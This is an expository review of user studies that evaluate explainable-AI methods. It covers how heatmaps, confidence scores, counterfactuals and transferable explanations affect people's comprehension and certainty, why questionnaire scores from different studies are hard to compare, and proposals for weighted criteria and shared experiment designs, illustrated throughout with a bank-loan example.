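Labarta and colleagues tested whether six kinds of explanation help people judge if an image classifier is right. Their 139 participants, recruited mainly through a Berlin university's social media pages, completed the survey in 2022. Each participant saw 24 pictures, four for each kind of explanation. The classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, had classified two of each four correctly. Participants saw the picture, its correct label and one explanation, but not the classifier's answer, and had to say whether that answer was correct.

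Five of the methods (GradCAM, LRP, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients) produced heatmaps showing which parts of the picture had influenced the classifier. The sixth, Confidence Scores, gave the scores of the classifier's top three answers.

| Explanation | Judgments that were right | Judged correct when it was | Judged correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Scores | 70% | 75% | 36% |
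| GradCAM | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| LRP | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| SHAP | 56% | 34% | 22% |
| LIME | 55% | 59% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53% | 56% | 50% |

Users did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing with all six methods, but Labarta and colleagues conclude that only the scores helped substantially. With the scores, users beat guessing by 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for GradCAM and less for the others. Users also did significantly better with the scores than with any of the heatmap methods.

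The paper's other main conclusion, that SHAP was by far the best at getting people to question the classifier, is misleading. People with SHAP heatmaps rejected 78% of the wrong answers, but they also rejected about two-thirds of the correct ones, so SHAP seems mostly to have made them suspicious. Someone who rejected every answer would have caught all the wrong ones without using the heatmaps.

Even the small benefits of the heatmaps are doubtful, because nobody judged the pictures without an explanation. A cluttered photograph or an unusual breed of dog suggests that the classifier may have failed, so people might have beaten 50% from the picture alone. The scoring could also penalise a good explanation. Labarta and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised a horse from a photographer's tag in the corner. A participant who saw the tag highlighted might reasonably say that the classifier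 had failed, but that answer would be scored as a mistake.

The task also reverses the usual situation, as the paper partly acknowledges. Participants knew the correct answer but not the classifier's, whereas a loan officer sees the model's decision without knowing whether the applicant would repay. The scores also had an advantage because they come close to answering the question participants faced, while a heatmap needs interpretation. They would do badly for other purposes, since a refused applicant could not learn what to change from a score of 58%.

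This is good evidence that displayed scores can be useful, but it doesn't extend to the other two meanings of confidence. The researchers didn't retrain the classifiers or ask participants how certain they felt.

Researchers can also test whether people understand the confidence score. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) gives participants several cases and asks which one the model will be more confident about. It compares two types of counterfactual explanation against a condition with no explanation. In the bank example, participants could compare two new applicants and choose the one with the higher confidence score. Someone could choose correctly every time and still believe a badly calibrated score, so researchers would need a separate test of whether people know when to believe it.

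### Separating certainty from comprehension

*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes the 3-C framework, which measures comprehension, confidence and contentment separately. Comprehension is how much of the information in an explanation the user has understood, and it includes knowing what the explanation leaves out. Confidence is how certain the user is of their own understanding, and contentment is how reliable and informative they find the explanation.

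In the paper's example, an applicant is refused a loan because of their income of €42,000. Participants judge whether raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision, answering "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know". The explanation doesn't mention repayments, so participants who understand its limits should choose "can't say", while those who are confused can choose "don't know". Participants also say how confident they are in an answer they have just given and, for contentment, whether the explanation was easy to interpret. After a second explanation, they answer questions of all three kinds again.

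Small and colleagues published only a plan, but some of them soon ran a similar experiment with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*). Every participant saw four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a disease: the model's structure, a chart of each feature's importance, a counterfactual, and a plot of how the prediction changes as two features vary.

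Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their certainty in each judgment from 0 to 100. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of its two statements. For example, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index (BMI) and insulin overall, but not whether higher values would raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement that raising both would increase the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer".

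When the explanation gave enough information to determine the answer, 85% of people answered correctly with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. When it didn't, only 39% answered correctly with the counterfactual, and significantly fewer did with each of the others. Guessing among the three possible answers would be correct 33% of the time.

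The certainty ratings barely reflected this difference. For statements that the explanation settled, certainty averaged 72 out of 100, and accuracy averaged 64% across the four explanations. For the other statements, certainty averaged 67, at least 28 points higher than accuracy with any of the explanations. With the importance chart and the model's structure, people who wrongly thought they could answer were significantly more certain than those who recognised that they couldn't. People who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at recognising what was missing.

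Some of these mistakes may not be misreadings. Many people know that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and a model trained on medical records has probably learned the same. Someone who answers "true" for that reason may be right about the model, even though the chart didn't tell them. Xuan and colleagues count this as a misinterpretation, so their results may overstate how often people misread the explanations. But the participants had to answer from the explanation alone, and a loan officer who confuses general knowledge with what the bank's model does will misjudge the model whenever the two differ.

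Participants also found the plot and the importance chart easier to understand and more detailed than the other two explanations. A researcher who chose by perceived ease would therefore have picked the two explanations that gave most people a false sense of what they could infer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that clears up the likely misreading. The bank could put its counterfactual below the table of contributions, so applicants wouldn't have to guess from "−0.12" what a higher income would do.

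Other studies have found similar gaps between ratings and understanding. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested explanations of a tool that assesses cancer risk. Users rated one type of explanation higher for comprehension and trust, but the researchers found no evidence in objective tests that it improved comprehension. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan study, self-reported understanding differed between feature-based and counterfactual explanations. One participant found that the explanations made deciding easy but wasn't sure they were reliable, a distinction that a single rating of "confidence" would have hidden.

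### Charts, text and certainty

An experiment published in 2025 varied the type of explanation and its presentation. Of its 280 online participants, half predicted people's risk of obesity and half predicted defendants' risk of reoffending. They saw a feature attribution, a rule (a set of conditions that is usually enough to produce the model's prediction) or a counterfactual, as either a chart or text. A control group saw only the model's predictions.

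For each of four people, participants made a prediction and rated their certainty, then saw the model's prediction and any explanation. They ticked the features that they thought the model had used, and then gave a new prediction and certainty rating. The researchers scored the ticked features in two ways:

precision = ticked features that the explanation names / all ticked features

recall = ticked features that the explanation names / all features that the explanation names

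Suppose a counterfactual names only exercise and family history, and a participant ticks both of those and age. Recall is 2/2, or 1, but precision is 2/3.

The type of explanation strongly affected precision. In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, over 0.5 with feature attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, roughly the same as in the control group. But a questionnaire at the end found no significant differences in self-reported understanding, trust or satisfaction, and people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with precision or recall.

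People may have understood the model despite the low precision for counterfactuals. A counterfactual names only the features that would have to change, so it can omit others that the model uses. If the obesity model did use age, the participant in the example was right about the model but was marked wrong. Asking what would happen if a feature changed would have been a fairer test of counterfactuals.

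Presentation affected certainty more than the type of explanation did. In the obesity task, people who saw charts became more certain of their predictions than people who read text. But people who read text were better at recalling which features were in the explanation when it was a feature attribution or a rule. Charts gave better recall only for counterfactuals. None of these effects of presentation was significant in the reoffending task.

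The experiment recorded how people's certainty changed but not whether the new predictions were more accurate, so it didn't test whether that certainty was justified. Greater certainty correlated with following the model (0.43 and 0.49 in the two tasks). If the bank switched from text to charts, its loan officers might accept more of the model's recommendations without understanding them any better.

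### Relating one explanation to another

People also apply what they have learned about one model to another. Suppose the bank has a second model, for credit cards. Each missed payment above the average lowers the estimate by 0.03 in the loan model and by 0.09 in the card model. A loan officer who assumes that the two models work alike will expect two extra missed payments to lower a card applicant's estimate by 0.06, when they lower it by 0.18.

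Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, try to prevent such errors by explaining how the second model differs from the first. Their method uses linear explanations, which give each feature a weight. To estimate the model's output, the user multiplies each weight by how far the feature is from its average, adds up the results, and adds the average output. The method then converts the weights for the first domain, w₁, into those for the second, w₂:

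w₂ = A w₁ + b

Here A is a matrix that scales or combines the old weights, and b is a list of amounts to add. The paper covers three kinds of transfer.

In subspace transfer, the task stays the same but the cases differ, and the explanation gives an amount to add to some weights. In the paper's example, each extra thousand square feet adds $63,000 to the price of a small house but $240,000 to the price of a large one, so the user adds $177,000 to the weight for size.

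In task transfer, the features stay the same but the model predicts something else, and the explanation shows how much each weight is multiplied. When a user moves from diabetes to heart disease, the weight for age becomes 1.6 times bigger, the weight for BMI barely changes, and the weight for average blood sugar becomes 5.1 times smaller and reverses direction. If the other weights were the same, the bank would only have to explain that missed payments count three times as much for cards.

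In attributes transfer, the task stays the same but the features differ. A doctor may think about BMI, while a patient thinks about weight and height. Suppose each extra point of BMI adds 3 points to a risk score. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, an extra kilogram adds about 0.35 to BMI and an extra centimetre subtracts about 0.28. In the patient's terms, an extra kilogram therefore adds about 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 points to the risk score, and an extra centimetre subtracts about 3 × 0.28 = 0.84.

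The method fits both explanations together and penalises differences between them, so that users have few changes to remember. If the penalty is too strong, the explanations will look more alike than the models are, and users will learn a simple but slightly inaccurate relationship.

### The experiments on transfer

Wang and colleagues tested task transfer with 400 people and attributes transfer with 222. They left out subspace transfer because earlier research had covered it. In each experiment, some participants worked on health risks and others on air pollution. In the task experiment, the health group learned about heart disease and diabetes, and the pollution group learned about fine and coarse particles.

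All participants saw explanations for the first domain. For the second, the task experiment compared four conditions: no explanation, the first domain's explanation again, a separate explanation of the second domain, and the transferable explanation. The attributes experiment left out the repeated first-domain explanation because it would have revealed feature values that participants weren't supposed to see.

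Over 20 trials, participants estimated outputs with the weights hidden, estimated again with an explanation on the screen if they had one, and then saw the right answers. Afterwards, they tried to recall the weights and describe how the two domains were related. Finally, they rated how helpful and easy to use the explanations were and how clearly the explanations showed the relationship. Sessions typically took about 70 minutes, and participants earned a bonus for accurate answers.

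In the task experiment, people with transferable explanations generally estimated outputs in the second domain most accurately. They were also best at judging how much larger or smaller each weight was in that domain. The paper's text describes this group's recall as the best too, but its summary of the air pollution results shows no real difference between this group and those that saw either ordinary explanation.

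By contrast, the ratings differed significantly between conditions in only two of 14 tests, both for air pollution. In those tests, people found any explanation of the second domain more helpful than none, and found the relationship clearest with the transferable explanation.

In the 222-person experiment, none of the 14 tests on ratings was significant, but for both topics the type of explanation significantly affected recall of the second domain's weights. For air pollution, people with transferable explanations also best understood how the two sets of features were related. The paper reports the same for health risks, but that test's p-value of 0.0148 is slightly above the threshold of 0.0114 the researchers had set to account for running many tests. For health risks, the transferable explanation also gave no clear advantage over a separate explanation in recall or in estimating outputs.

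Smaller studies in which students thought aloud suggest why the ratings were so flat. Some students found the transferable explanation complex but useful for comparing two diseases, and several preferred a separate explanation because it was easier. In the attributes version, a public administration student and a nursing student didn't understand the grid that related the two sets of features. People may have learned more from the transferable explanation but found it harder to follow, and these effects could have cancelled out in the helpfulness ratings.

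The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because everyone answered questions about the relationship between the weights, but only the transferable group had seen it stated explicitly. The better estimates are stronger evidence, but they are estimates of the linear explanation's output, not the model's. A participant could predict the explanation's output perfectly and still be wrong about the model wherever the explanation was unfaithful.

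### The survey's meaning of transferability

In the survey, transferability means reusing what one has learned on another problem. Wang and colleagues tested only part of this, because their explanation tells people how to adapt what they know, whereas the survey is about whether people can reuse their understanding without being told how.

The closest test of transferability is the group that received no explanation for the second domain. These people had learned about the first domain and had to work out the second from that, and they generally did worst. In the think-aloud studies, students without a second explanation tended to apply the first domain's weights unchanged or with small adjustments. A good explanation of one model can therefore mislead people about the next, unless something warns them that the models differ.

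Neither experiment tested the other half of the survey's definition, which is seeing a model's limits. The researchers chose related pairs of domains and state that the method won't work for problems as different as house prices and medical diagnosis. Participants never had to decide whether a transfer made sense. For the bank, that decision may matter more than the exact weights. A data scientist who can convert every weight from the loan model to the card model may still not notice that neither model works for people who have just moved to the country and have no credit history.

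### What ratings miss and what performance tests miss

Researchers can judge whether a rating of certainty is right only by comparing it with an answer. The same is true of a rating of how clear a relationship seems, because a loan officer who wrongly believes that two models are identical will find the relationship between them very clear.

Performance tests avoid this problem but detect only the errors that their questions allow. If Xuan and colleagues had offered only "true" and "false" as answers, they couldn't have seen that people draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. Similarly, if every transfer in an experiment is valid, the experiment can't identify people who would also make invalid ones. Performance tests also don't measure how much effort an explanation takes to use. Participants who are paid for accuracy may study a grid of numbers for an hour, but a busy loan officer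 might ignore it. The low ratings for ease would have been a useful warning of this.

Neither method can establish confidence in the survey's sense, which the bank can check only by retraining its model.

A better test of transfer would measure both performance and certainty, and include a case where the transfer fails. Suppose loan officers learn about the loan model, then predict the card model's decisions, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. For salaried applicants, they are right 80% of the time and 80% sure on average. For self-employed applicants, whom the card model treats quite differently, they are right 45% of the time but still 78% sure, and almost nobody chooses "can't tell". Together, the accuracy and certainty figures show that the officers haven't noticed that their understanding doesn't extend to self-employed applicants.

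## Why scores from different studies and methods are hard to compare

Researchers who test explanations on users seldom measure them in the same way. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers that compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. Together, the papers measured 30 components of what the review calls a meaningful explanation. Eleven are qualities of the explanation, such as being compact or actionable, 17 concern the experience of working with the AI system, and two are task performance and the discovery of new insights. Only 19 papers used a questionnaire or other evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used.

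Papers that shared a framework often changed it. Five used scales that McKnight and colleagues had developed to measure trust in online vendors. One kept the original questions about what people believe of the system, with seven possible answers to each. Another used one question each about the system's benevolence and competence, with five possible answers, and a third didn't report which questions it used. Average scores from these studies aren't comparable, even though all five papers cite the same source.

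Of the four papers that Kim and colleagues list as using Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, two used eight items with five possible answers, which matches the finished scale. Kim and colleagues report that none of the four used the scale in its original form, but this is probably too harsh, because they describe the original as nine items with three possible answers, which is how Hoffman's experts judged the draft.

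*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 82 medical papers. Most of the researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused a question from an earlier study. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 papers and checked whether anyone had validated the questionnaires in them.

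| Quality | Questionnaires | Validated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

Only 26 of the 65 papers measured whether the explanations were useful or satisfying. The rest evaluated a system that came with explanations but measured neither quality. Mangold and colleagues left out papers that didn't describe their measures clearly, so the literature as a whole may be worse than the table suggests.

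### One word for several qualities

In the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, "trust" covered six things: trust in the system itself, willingness to adopt it, and belief in its competence, benevolence, integrity, or predictability. A loan officer could find the bank's model competent and predictable but doubt that its designers considered applicants' interests. That officer's "trust" would be high in a study that measured belief in competence and low in one that measured belief in benevolence.

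The vocabulary is also very large. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar about XAI evaluation at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many of them synonyms or near-synonyms. Speith recommended that researchers state what each measure is about, since understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding a model are three different things.

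Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues tried to solve the problem by defining "atomic" properties, whose definitions don't overlap. They read the questions in each paper and recorded what the questions measured, whatever the paper called it. This led them to split understanding into two properties. For example, a study of a hospital tool called CORONET asked people whether a scatterplot was easy to interpret and whether they understood when and why the tool might be wrong. A doctor could easily answer yes to the first question but not the second.

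In practice, the properties can overlap, and a single property can cover questions that measure different things. The review's text uses the scatterplot question as an example of understanding an explanation, but its appendix lists it under cognitive load. Under "information expectedness", which is how far users anticipated what an explanation told them, the appendix includes a question about whether a heatmap matched the doctor's own judgment and another about whether a system "generates new insights". A high score on the first question means the information was expected, while a high score on the second means it was unexpected, so averaging the two would be meaningless.

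The questions listed under confidence vary almost as much. The review defines confidence as a user's belief that a decision is correct. Many studies asked doctors how confident they were in a decision, but one asked them to rate the statement "I feel very confident about using the system", which someone could agree with because the system was easy to use.

Reviewers disagree about the boundaries between attributes. Some papers claimed to measure reliance by recording how often people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's advice. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reclassified this as "explanation power", because changing one's mind isn't the same as being willing to hand over control. Stumpf and colleagues, however, recommend this kind of measurement as a test of reliance. Mangold and colleagues group trust and reliance under one heading, while the Dagstuhl report strictly separates trust,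 an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour.

### Different baselines and tasks

Two studies can measure the same thing and reach opposite conclusions if they use different baselines. A feature attribution may do better than no explanation, for example, but no better than a counterfactual. XAI has had few replications of any kind, but at Dagstuhl Nava Tintarev described a series of them with group recommender systems, which suggest items such as restaurants to several people together. Tintarev said that researchers replicating a study should pay attention to the baseline, the complexity of the task, and whether each participant sees one condition or all of them.

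Scores also depend on how often the model's advice is correct. Suppose that loan officers in two studies behave identically, following 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, and that every decision is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice gives the correct decision. If the model is right for 85% of applicants in one study, the officers make 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 82.5% of their decisions correctly. If it is right for half of them in the other, the officers make 65% correctly. A reader comparing the two percentages would think that one study's explanation was much better.

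People also need different things from the same kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues describe interviews about two AI systems in finance, one for approving credit and one for detecting fraud. Both gave non-technical experts a score and a list of the factors that contributed most to it. The fraud investigators found the list insufficient because they had to combine the factors into a plausible story of how someone might have committed the fraud. The people working on credit didn't mention this need, presumably because approving credit mostly involves checking factors one by one. If both groups rated whether the explanation contained enough detail, the fraud system would probably score lower, even if its list was just as accurate.

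### Different participants

Of the 77 user studies in the 73 papers, 26 tested professionals who would use the system in their work, with an average of 24 participants. Another 18 tested ordinary people who were the intended users, with an average of 141 participants, and 33 tested people who weren't the intended users, often recruited online, with an average of 165. Scores from the most relevant participants therefore tend to be the least precise. Samples were often even smaller in the medical review, where 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 acknowledged this as a limitation.

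Professional experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Four of the medical papers examined how it affected performance. In one, residents did better than specialists when they worked without explanations, while in another, senior doctors did better than junior ones. A third found no significant difference. In the fourth, adding explanations to the AI's advice helped the most experienced doctors the most and hurt the least experienced the most. That study's average effect would therefore depend on how many doctors of each experience level the researchers recruited.

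These differences make it hard to tell even whether explanations are better than none. Among the studies that tested this, Kim and colleagues found that some showed no benefit, some showed a clear one, and others showed a benefit only on certain measures, for certain users or from certain types of explanation. There may be a pattern in these results that could help a bank decide when to provide explanations. But when two studies differ in their questions, baselines, tasks and participants at once, nobody can tell which difference explains their different results.

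### A heatmap, a rule and a paragraph

Comparing methods within one study avoids many of these problems, but explanations can still be hard to compare because they come in different formats. Suppose the bank's model also uses a year of account transactions. One method could explain a refusal with a calendar that marks in red the days that counted against the applicant. Another could give a rule, such as "refuse if the account was overdrawn on more than 30 days", and a third could produce a paragraph about the applicant's spending.

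Questions written for one format don't suit the others. Questions in the medical studies covered how closely a heatmap's highlighted areas matched the doctor's judgment, whether a bar chart was easy to interpret, and whether a group of sentences was truthful. A paragraph has no highlighted areas, and it is unclear what it would mean for a red square on a calendar to be truthful. A general question about "sufficient detail" works for all three formats, but people may think of the number of red days when rating the calendar and of the writing when rating the paragraph.

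Calculated measures have the same difficulty. To test the faithfulness of the calendar, the bank could delete the transactions on the red days and measure how much the estimate changes. Stumpf and colleagues note that masking important features in this way suits only explanations that rank features. To test the rule, the bank could check how often the rule and the model give the same decision on new applications. The paragraph contains no score or condition to test, so someone would first have to turn it into a list of claims. Even if each test produced a score of 0.8, the scores would measure three different quantities, so the bank couldn't conclude that the formats were equally faithful.

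### Twelve criteria and six usage contexts

Even if scores on every quality were comparable, someone would still have to decide how much each quality matters. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of 12 criteria, drawn from the research literature, in each of six contexts where someone might want an explanation. Ratings ran from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the average ratings for two of the contexts.

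| Criterion | What the explanation does | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Describes truthfully how the AI reaches its recommendations | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Translucence | Is open about its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | Covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many cases | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Uncertainty communication | Shows how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
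| Stability | Stays consistent for similar cases | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Interactivity | Answers follow-up questions | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Actionability | Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Coherence | Agrees with what the user already knows | 3.43 | 3.27 |
| Personalisation | Suits the user's needs and preferences | 3.58 | 2.87 |
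| Compactness | Gives only necessary information | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Novelty | Tells the user something new or surprising | 3.18 | 2.73 |

In decision support, someone uses an explanation to decide a particular case, as the loan officer does. In auditing, someone checks whether the model meets legal or ethical standards. The other contexts are improving the model, assessing what it can do, adjusting how it behaves, and learning about the subject from it.

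Completeness differs most between the two columns. An auditor has to know everything the model uses, in case one of the inputs is illegal. One expert said that completeness mattered for understanding a whole system, which was mostly unnecessary for deciding about a single case. Comprehensibility, at 4.24, was among the most important criteria for assessing what a model can do, because people doing this want a quick impression.

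The 12 criteria only partly match the eight attributes. Interactivity is on both lists. Comprehensibility covers half of accessibility, and actionability is close to informativeness. Translucence resembles transferability but concerns the explanation's limits rather than the model's. The criteria don't cover causality or fairness, and trust is missing because Liao and colleagues left out the outcomes of using explanations. A study could therefore report good scores on all 12 criteria without assessing three of the eight attributes.

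### What experts and crowd workers wanted

The ratings came from two surveys. In one, 35 XAI experts, nearly all of them researchers, each considered one of five applications, such as loan evaluation or medical diagnosis. In the other, 32 online crowd workers who owned financial assets considered an AI system that helps people invest. The crowd workers skipped the context of improving a model, since most had no experience with it.

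Both groups ranked faithfulness first overall, followed by translucence, uncertainty communication and stability in slightly different orders. Liao and colleagues point out that few XAI methods do much to communicate uncertainty or their limitations, two of the qualities that people rated highest.

Crowd workers and experts disagreed most clearly about personalisation. Over the five contexts that both groups rated, crowd workers gave it an average of about 3.9 and experts 3.2. Crowd workers also cared more about coherence (3.7 against 3.2) and less about compactness (3.0 against 3.45). Their preference for coherence is understandable but risky, because an explanation can score well on coherence by confirming a mistaken belief.

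Liao and colleagues also conclude that experts and crowd workers saw interactivity differently. For decision support, the experts rated it 4.29, the highest of any criterion, and the crowd workers rated it 3.81. The researchers suggest that ordinary users would rather have the system offer the right explanation than have to ask for it. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because their averages over the five shared contexts were 4.0 and 3.9, and a statistical test found no sign that the gap between the groups depended on both the criterion and the context (p = 0.53).

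The experts' ratings also didn't vary significantly with the application, but with about seven experts for each one, the survey could have missed quite large differences. A bigger limitation is that people rated descriptions of criteria without using any explanations, so the ratings are best treated as a record of what people think they want. Someone who considers faithfulness very important may be unable to recognise it, or may ignore it in favour of a pleasant chart.

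### How an auditor's weights change the ranking

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A researcher would score a method on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight for a given context, and add up the results. A low total would be a warning against using the method in that context. For instance, they expect explanations that show similar examples to do well for decision support but badly for auditing, because such explanations are easy to understand but incomplete.

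Suppose the bank scores two methods from 0 to 10 on five of the criteria. The scores are made up, but the weights are the auditing ratings from the survey.

| Criterion | Auditor's weight | Feature attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.66 | 8 | 7 |
| Completeness | 4.28 | 9 | 2 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.60 | 5 | 8 |
| Actionability | 3.34 | 2 | 8 |
| Compactness | 2.84 | 5 | 6 |
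| **Average with equal weights** | | 5.80 | 6.20 |
| **Average with auditor's weights** | | 6.13 | 6.08 |

With equal weights, the counterfactual wins. The auditor's weights add up to 18.72, so the attribution's weighted average is:

(8 × 4.66 + 9 × 4.28 + 5 × 3.60 + 2 × 3.34 + 5 × 2.84) / 18.72 = 6.13

The same calculation gives the counterfactual 6.08, which is slightly lower. If the ratings for decision support were used as weights, it would score higher, 6.37 to 5.75. Readers of a paper that reported only an overall score would not see this reversal.

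The auditor's ranking would reverse if the counterfactual had scored 7 for compactness instead of 6, because it would then have won by 6.23 to 6.13. The weights also depend on how one reads the survey's scale. A criterion that every participant rated "not important" would have an average rating of 1 and still count towards the total. Subtracting 1 from every weight fixes this and widens the attribution's lead from 0.05 to 0.21. Neither version is obviously right, because participants rated importance but were not asked how many points of compactness they would give up for a point of faithfulness. The bank should therefore publish the separate scores as well as any total, so that others can apply their own weights.

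### Shared scales

Mangold and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise their instructions and procedures and use validated questionnaires, including Hoffman's satisfaction scale and a trust scale for XAI that Hoffman and colleagues assembled from older ones. Kim and colleagues argue that if two studies used identical questions and got different results, researchers could start looking for real causes, such as differences in the users or the kind of decision.

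Researchers don't agree on which scales should be standard. Stumpf and colleagues warn that Hoffman's trust questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues object that standard questionnaires combine several properties into one score, and noticed that some studies reported the answers question by question instead. If everyone adopted a flawed scale, results would be easier to compare but no more accurate.

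A shared scale is still useful as a supplement. A study could include one standard questionnaire, unaltered, alongside the questions and tasks that suit its own purpose, and publish the average for each item. Later researchers could then compare the items they trust and ignore the others. The questionnaire would take each participant only a few minutes. Differences in format would still be a problem, because people may interpret the same item differently when the explanation is a calendar than when it is a paragraph.

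### Criteria chosen by context

Another remedy is to compare explanations only within a context, without seeking universal scores. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues propose that researchers start from the medical task and its users, then consider the AI system and the design of the explanation before choosing what to measure. Under their proposal, researchers check which properties they can measure without taking up users' time, rank the rest, and keep the most important ones that fit into a session.

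For auditing, Stumpf and colleagues drop reliance and the joint performance of person and AI, since an auditor isn't trying to make better decisions with the model's help. They keep fidelity (their term for faithfulness), stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, and the auditor's actual understanding. They also keep self-reported trust, which is strange because an explanation that reveals discrimination should lower trust.

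The approach depends on researchers agreeing on the contexts. The Dagstuhl report treats auditing and assessing a model's capabilities as one context, but participants in the survey by Liao and colleagues had quite different priorities for the two. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing and 3.45 for assessing capabilities. Researchers might also choose the context after seeing the results, and present a method that did badly with loan officers as a tool for auditors. They can guard against this by naming the context and the criteria before they collect data.

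### Reusable experiment designs

The Dagstuhl seminar aimed to develop experiments that other researchers could reuse. Its participants started from the 12 criteria and found them too focused on technical qualities. They listed gaps including trust, reliance, cognitive load and accessibility. Their own definitions state whether each value comes from the model or a person, and whether it is objective or subjective, so perceived and actual understanding have separate entries.

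One design is set in an intensive care unit with a single free bed. A nurse reads about several patients and decides whom to admit. The nurse then sees an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency and can change the decision. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second also sees a counterfactual, which shows what would have made another patient more urgent, and a third sees how much each input contributed to placing one patient above another. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers analyse the cases where it is wrong separately. Afterwards, the nurses fill in questionnaires on trust, satisfaction and perceived understanding.

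If two teams used the same patients, ranking and mistakes and changed only the explanation, their scores would no longer differ because of baseline or task. The design isn't ready for this yet. It leaves the number of decisions open, mentioning five patients in one place and ten in another, and nobody has collected the cases. A related design, for doctors correcting a model that classifies tumours, would use 20 images with three mistakes, because more mistakes might destroy the doctors' trust. But each doctor would then have only three chances to catch an error, so the study would need many doctors to measure how well they catch errors.

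A standard experiment can also become so influential that developers design explanations that work well for its patients but fail elsewhere. Using several sets of cases, with some kept private until the test, would reduce this risk but take a lot of experts' time.

### Checking faithfulness before trust

None of these remedies deals with a method that scores well on one quality and very badly on another. A weighted average lets high scores for clarity and brevity make up for an explanation being untrue. Suppose the bank tells refused applicants, falsely, that paying off £500 of debt would get them the loan. This explanation might score 1 for faithfulness and 2 for completeness, but 10 for comprehensibility, actionability and compactness, if applicants did the rating. With equal weights it would average 6.6 and beat both honest methods. With the auditor's weights it would average 5.93, only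 slightly behind the counterfactual.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a structure that could prevent this. It argues that desiderata, the things people want from XAI, depend on each other, with goals such as trust and accountability resting on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. Researchers would draw the desiderata as points on a diagram, with an arrow from one to another if the first must be satisfied before it makes sense to pursue the second. They would then work out which desiderata current methods can achieve and turn the gaps into specific research tasks.

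To build the diagram, researchers ask what each desideratum applies to (the AI system, the explanation method, a particular explanation, the user or an institution), what purpose it serves, and what justifies it. In the paper's example of a legal audit, the auditor must be able to access and understand explanations and learn about the system from them before using them to judge properties such as fairness and robustness. Those properties in turn come before legal compliance.

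Stumpf and colleagues independently recommend a similar order, in which researchers verify that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. The bank would make the suggested change to each application and check that the decision changes. The false advice about £500 would fail this check, so the bank would leave its high clarity scores out of the comparison. The same check helps when comparing published results. Suppose one counterfactual method gets an average trust rating of 5.8 out of 7 and another gets 5.2, but the first method's advice reverses the model's decision in only 60% of cases and the second's in 98%. The 5.8 rating then suggests that people trust the first method too much, and the bank should choose the second.

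Researchers can use the order to interpret trust ratings, but it shouldn't stop them from collecting those ratings. Without the ratings, they could miss cases where an unfaithful explanation leads people to trust a system.

Some of the proposed dependencies are also doubtful. In its example of human oversight, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* claims that the robustness of an AI system ultimately depends on that of the XAI method. But the bank can test its model's robustness by retraining it, which requires no explanations. The paper acknowledges that its diagrams rest on its authors' judgment, that other experts might draw them differently, and that nobody has tested them on a large scale.

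Starting with faithfulness is also difficult. Stumpf and colleagues found many definitions of it in the literature, each leading to a different calculation. A bank that accepted only methods scoring above 0.8 could accept a method under one calculation and reject it under another. Two researchers who both started with faithfulness could therefore still disagree about which trust ratings to count.
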